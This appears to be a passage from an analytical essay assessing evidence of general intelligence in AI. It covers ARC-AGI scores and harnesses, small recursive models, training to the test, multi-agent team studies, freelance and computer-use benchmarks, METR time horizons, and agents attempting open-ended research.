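The harness probably helped a good deal, though. When ARC Prize tested Opus 5 in July, models had solved only six of the 25 public games in its tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In the Strands harness, the model kept a complete log of each game, searched it with its own programs, and wrote 734 scripts in all. The Strands team calls this the same minimal harness that developers use every day, but that is only partly true, because the design borrows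 from PRO-LONG, whose developers helped test ARC-AGI-3 before its release.

### The hierarchy that made little difference

The most careful test of an architecture on these puzzles involved the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented in June 2025. The model had only 27 million parameters (another word for weights). Its design was inspired by the brain, with one module working slowly on abstract plans while another did fast, detailed computations. It scored about 41% on the public version 1 puzzles, a remarkable result for a network thousands of times smaller than a leading language model. On hidden puzzles, ARC Prize measured 32% for version 1 and 2% for version 2.

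The obvious explanation was the hierarchy, so ARC Prize ran an ablation. ARC Prize published it in August 2025 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It had three main findings:

- An ordinary transformer of about the same size, in place of the two modules, came within about 5 percentage points of the original without any tuning.
- Most of the benefit came from a loop in which the model repeatedly revised its answer. Adding a single revision raised the score by 13 points.
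- When the researchers trained the model only on the example pairs from the test puzzles, and left out all the other puzzles, it still scored 31%.

The third finding weakens any claim of generality the most. Before the test, the model trained on each test puzzle's example pairs and learned a separate code for every puzzle, so it could not attempt a new puzzle without more training. What it had learned from other puzzles accounted for only about 10 of its 41 points.

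Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design in October 2025. Her Tiny Recursive Model drops the hierarchy and the brain analogy, and uses one small network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2, better than the larger model on both. ARC Prize gave her paper first prize that year.

Even these revisions may not be necessary. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small, plain transformer matched both models after 90 minutes of training on one graphics card. Cognizant claims that a 75-million-parameter model trained only on ARC data scored about 76% on the public version 1 puzzles. Cognizant adapted the model to the puzzle format, for example by preserving the two-dimensional layout of the grids.

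A narrow system can do very well on ARC-AGI-1, as Cognizant's model did without being able to write a sentence or play a game. Its score fell to about 17% on version 2, but by the end of 2026, specialised systems had passed that version too. The competition's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25% of the hidden version 2 puzzles. Her team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms that four teams exceeded 85%.

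One small result supports the forum commenter's expectation that different methods would achieve more together than separately. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program without any neural network that solved 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles. They combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, and the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The exact gain is uncertain because the 24% and 31.53% scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles.

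### Training for the test

AI systems have taken less time to do well on each version of ARC-AGI than on the one before. Version 1 took about five years. Leading models passed 90% on version 2 within about 16 months, and on version 3 within six months, if we count the Provider Adapter.

One explanation is that the models are becoming much more general. Another is that developers train them for the test. A developer could do this without seeing the hidden tasks:

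1. Ask a model to invent puzzles that resemble the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat this until the training data covers nearly every kind of puzzle the test might include.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Part of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. The test represents colours as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. But Gemini's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, though not how much that data helped.

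The designers of version 3 tried to make such training less useful. They deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. They also checked whether a single program for two games could be much shorter than two separate programs. If it could, they took this as a sign that the games were too similar.

There is some evidence that general practice with this type of game still helps. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't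 show what Anthropic used for training.

Under Chollet's ratio, a model that practised on a million similar games deserves less credit than a person who performs equally well, because the model has had far more experience. The official score doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts only actions during the test.

### What saturation shows

OpenAI writes that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which is correct for the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, the best result in Faisal's December report was 81.2%, so there was still room to improve.

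ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it warned at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But a sceptic of AGI claims can't dismiss the result entirely on these grounds. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that when the test came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. He said this before he knew the outcome, which makes his judgement more credible than one formed afterwards.

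ARC Prize's researchers wrongly predicted that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than people. At its highest reasoning effort, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. But it cost much more than the human players, at roughly $340 per game in the 99.9% run. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

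This result is considerably better evidence of generality than GPS's or MC-AIXI's success on puzzles, because nobody wrote a description of each game for Astra, chose its settings game by game or gave it half a million practice moves. How much better it is depends on what OpenAI trained Astra on. If Astra had little practice with similar games, an approach that can't lead to general intelligence would have been very unlikely to produce this result. But if it had a lot of practice, the result mostly shows that current methods can master a type of task once developers know about it.

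The first scores on a new format are the least affected by this problem, because developers haven't had a chance to prepare for it. Models looked much weaker in these first results, scoring about 3% in early tests of version 2 and under 1% at the launch of version 3. But they improved a great deal between launches, so those early scores are a poor guide to today's models.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. It would test models that score nearly 100% on version 3 in a format new to both the models and their developers.

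## Language-model agents on real work

Most paid work is much less clearly defined than the games of ARC-AGI-3. A client who orders a website may not know what she wants until she sees a first version. The developer has to find out what matters to her, notice mistakes and judge when the site is good enough. Several research groups now test language models on longer, messier jobs. They run the models as agents, which take a long series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one.

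### A cognitive architecture around a language model

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, describe such agents with ideas from Soar and other classical architectures. A language model keeps no information from one call to the next, so the harness has to store what the agent knows and decide when to call the model. In their scheme, an agent has four kinds of memory:

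- Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, such as the goal and the latest observation.
- Episodic memory is a record of past events.
- Semantic memory holds facts.
- Procedural memory holds skills, partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's program code.

An agent's external actions, such as sending a message or clicking a button, affect the world outside it. Its internal actions affect only its memory. These are retrieval, which copies information from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the model to produce new information in working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory.

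One of their examples is a shopping assistant. Suppose a customer asks for a rain jacket that is lighter than her last one. The agent might handle the request like this:

1. The program puts her message into working memory.
2. It retrieves her earlier orders from episodic memory, which shows which jacket she means.
3. It retrieves the lighter rain jackets from semantic memory, which holds the shop's stock.
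4. The language model proposes some actions, such as showing her two jackets or asking about her budget, and judges which would help most.
5. The program carries out that action, and her reply starts a new cycle.
6. When the conversation ends, the model writes a summary, and the program saves it in episodic memory.

Soar goes through a similar cycle, but programmers had to write the rules that proposed and ranked actions, more than 8,000 of them for the simulated pilots. Here the language model proposes and ranks actions using general knowledge, so the same program could switch to another task, such as selling tents. The designer still decides what the agent remembers and when it learns. Sumers and colleagues also point out that an elaborate decision procedure can fit one problem better, while a simple one carries over more easily to others.

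The scheme can describe almost any agent, so fitting it is not evidence that an agent works. Ablations are more informative. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes a short program for each new skill and saves the ones that work, so that a program for fighting zombies can call an earlier one for making a sword. Sumers and colleagues report that Voyager did better than versions without this library, including on tasks it had not seen before, so the library added something to the model, at least in Minecraft.

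### One agent or a team

Developers often go further and combine several agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether this helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results.
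- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a manager, but its members can also talk to each other.

They tested these arrangements with up to nine models on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in total. They kept the tools, instructions and total computation the same, so the experiment isolated the effect of coordination. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

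| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

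The gain in financial analysis was large because the work splits easily into separate parts. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

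Adding agents had almost no effect on average across all the benchmarks and kinds of team (−0.3%). Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough rule at best. The decentralised team did slightly better on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical term that tests the rule most directly was also no longer reliable once the analysis accounted for having only six benchmarks.

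The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. That figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause. The proportion of failed tasks rose much less, by 10–30% across the different types of team.

Equal computation makes the comparison fair, but it puts teams at a disadvantage they might not have in practice. The average budget was only 4,800 tokens per attempt, and every message between agents used some of it. A company that adds agents usually pays for more computation too. Even then, costs can rise faster than the size of the team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and increased in larger teams.

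The second step of the inference is that an architecture combines the components. No arrangement was best on every benchmark, so a general system would have to recognise which one suits a new task. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of cases not used to fit it, but those cases came from the same six benchmarks. The formula predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark that they had left out entirely.

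### Patchwork AGI

Some researchers think general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and defines AGI as a system that can perform any task people can routinely perform.

In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent writing a financial report uses a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends, then combines everything into a summary. In a large enough market, agents could find and pay one another for such services without anyone designing the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure in this direction because a cheap specialist is often good enough, whereas the best general model costs too much for most jobs.

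This resembles OpenCog's plan to assemble general intelligence from narrow parts, but it avoids one of OpenCog's main difficulties. Language-model agents can exchange requests in ordinary English, so nobody has to build a special connection between each pair. The hypothesis is also a weaker argument for narrow systems than it seems, because the agents doing the trading are already quite broad.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. A fair test would also give the best single agent every tool in the network and the same total computation. Otherwise the network may succeed only because its members have different tools. The financial example has this problem, because one agent with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code could attempt the whole report.

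If the advantage of teams shrank as individual models improved, that would count against the hypothesis. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that shows signs of this, in which the strongest models often outperformed teams. They also tested 13 teams that mixed different models. The centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and the decentralised ones gained just 2 points. But this is a weak test of the idea, because the teams combined strong and weak models rather than specialists with complementary skills.

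More fundamentally, agents can't trade for a skill that nobody in the market has. Dividing the work can make agents more reliable, as MAKER showed by making a million correct moves. But if no agent can learn a job over several months the way a new employee does, hiring more agents may not fix that.

People could fill such gaps. Tomašev and colleagues would still accept a network with human help as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. For example, a network might qualify if it hired a plumber to fix a leaking pipe, but it would not qualify if it asked a person what to do next.

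Sumers and colleagues suggest counting the parts of a system as a single agent if their designers made them to depend on each other, and as several agents if each is useful separately. For judging generality, it matters more whether the whole system can complete an unfamiliar job that someone gives it. If it can, the system has that ability even if no single part does.

### Freelance projects

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made up of 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, games and audio editing. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

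An agent receives a project's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

The best agent in the first tests, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Evaluators found 36% of all the agents' submissions incomplete, and almost 18% had corrupted files. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one to the next.

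By July 2026 the best score was more than six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1% for Fable 5.) The new tests also used a better harness, which may explain part of the increase. In the first tests, GPT-5 scored 0.8% with one harness and 1.7% with another.

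A score of 16% shows that these agents could not replace most freelancers, but it is weak evidence against general intelligence. An ordinary person working alone would probably score below 16%, because every project requires specialist-level work and hardly anyone can animate a film, design a building and mix a soundtrack well enough to be paid for all three.

The kinds of failure are more revealing. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. A person who couldn't make an eight-minute video would still know that an eight-second one was too short. These examples come from the 2025 agents, and later ones may make fewer such mistakes.

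Mazeika and colleagues also simplified the work in the index. They left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and checked that each brief contained everything necessary, so the index doesn't test whether an agent can handle a client who is unsure what she wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index and two similar tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can take over whole professions.

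### Finished work and partial credit

Other tests measure whether an agent can use a computer as an office worker does. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has long tasks that involve several programs, such as finding information in one and using it in another. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), it has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. The tasks are hard partly because the agent must keep track of constraints, remember intermediate results and verify the finished work.

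The benchmark reports two scores. Binary accuracy counts only tasks that the agent completes in full, while partial accuracy also includes credit for the parts it got right in other tasks. If every task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, its partial score will be 90%, but it will complete only about 35% of the tasks (0.9 to the power of 10). An agent that completes 35% of the tasks and meets none of the requirements in the rest would score 35% on both measures.

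The first agent is more useful if someone can easily find and correct its mistakes. But if the task is to pay 40 suppliers and one payment goes to the wrong account, a partial score of 98% does little to make up for the error. Readers therefore learn little from a claim about the benchmark unless they know which of the two scores it refers to. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra sets a new standard for using computers and browsers, but a model could lead on partial credit and still fail to finish most jobs.

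Two more details make results on this test hard to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that can type commands directly as well as click and type in windows, whereas most of the official baselines can use only the windows. In the paper's tests, the same language model did the work, played the user who answers questions, and served in the evaluator. The model could miss the same errors when grading as when working, and so get credit for work that a person would reject.

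### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It first records how long skilled people take to do each task. Most of the tasks are in software. A model then attempts the same tasks. Its 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model itself may take much more or less time than they do.

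METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function from Epoch's index. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five.

The two horizons can be far apart. In November 2025, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A larger set of tasks later raised the first figure to 5 hours 20 minutes. The table compares the curve through the two original figures with the curve we would get if the model had a constant risk, in every minute of work, of making a mistake that made it fail the task.

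| Time a person needs | Curve through METR's two figures | Constant risk of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

If the risk had been constant, the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half. The model failed more of the short tasks than a constant risk would predict, which suggests that its success depended on the kind of task as well as the length, as we would expect from a jagged model. Measurement error could also explain part of the effect, since the time one person takes is an imprecise guide to a task's difficulty.

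METR's 50% horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, so the models were becoming more reliable as well as managing longer tasks.

METR puts the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60, METR would need many tasks that take people several days and that the models often fail. Such tasks are expensive because someone must first pay skilled people to do them.

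A time horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean a model can do any job that takes two working days. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score most of them. By contrast, a new employee spends most of the first two days learning things nobody has written down.

### Two open research questions

Nobody can write complete instructions for a research project, because part of the work is deciding what evidence would answer the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from its training data.

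The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same question, and their answers weren't online for the agents to find. These researchers graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

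Both papers still got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were similar to those of the human researchers, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their budget for the model unspent.

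The agents could also ask for reviews from other AI systems. Their own reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they needed to redesign the experiments. Fable 5.2 could fix most faults once Mollick pointed them out, but these agents had a list of theirs and still couldn't deal with the serious ones. (Since both papers were bad, the test doesn't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.)

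Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in similar ways, so the result doesn't depend on one model or harness. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The standard was also high, since NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. A rejection alone would be weak evidence about general intelligence, but a competent beginner with money and time left and a list of serious objections would probably have tried something else.

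### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI describe much greater success with research inside their own companies. All the figures below are self-reported:

- Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it added to its own software in May.
- In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make these ratings.
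- OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed some human intervention.

OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this.

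Both companies benefit if investors believe such claims, and outsiders can't check them. But the claims probably have some basis, because Kirgis and colleagues also found that agents could do the engineering. The agents behind the rejected papers failed at choosing experiments and changing direction, which OpenAI's definition of an intern largely leaves to people. The two sets of results would conflict only if most progress in AI depended on open-ended questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much does. If progress comes mainly from improving measurable scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without the judgement that the reviewers found lacking.

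That would matter for the pace of AI development, but it would be weaker evidence of generality. These companies know programming and machine learning best, have the most data about them, and can most easily grade them automatically. A model might become excellent at both and remain much worse at running a school.

"Claude" is also the name of a family of models, and Anthropic's 26% covers the work of many agents across the whole company over a period when the models changed. The other records in this debate belong to different models. Fable 5 scored about 16% on freelance work, Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Showing that one system has all these abilities would require running the same model in the same harness on every one of these tests.
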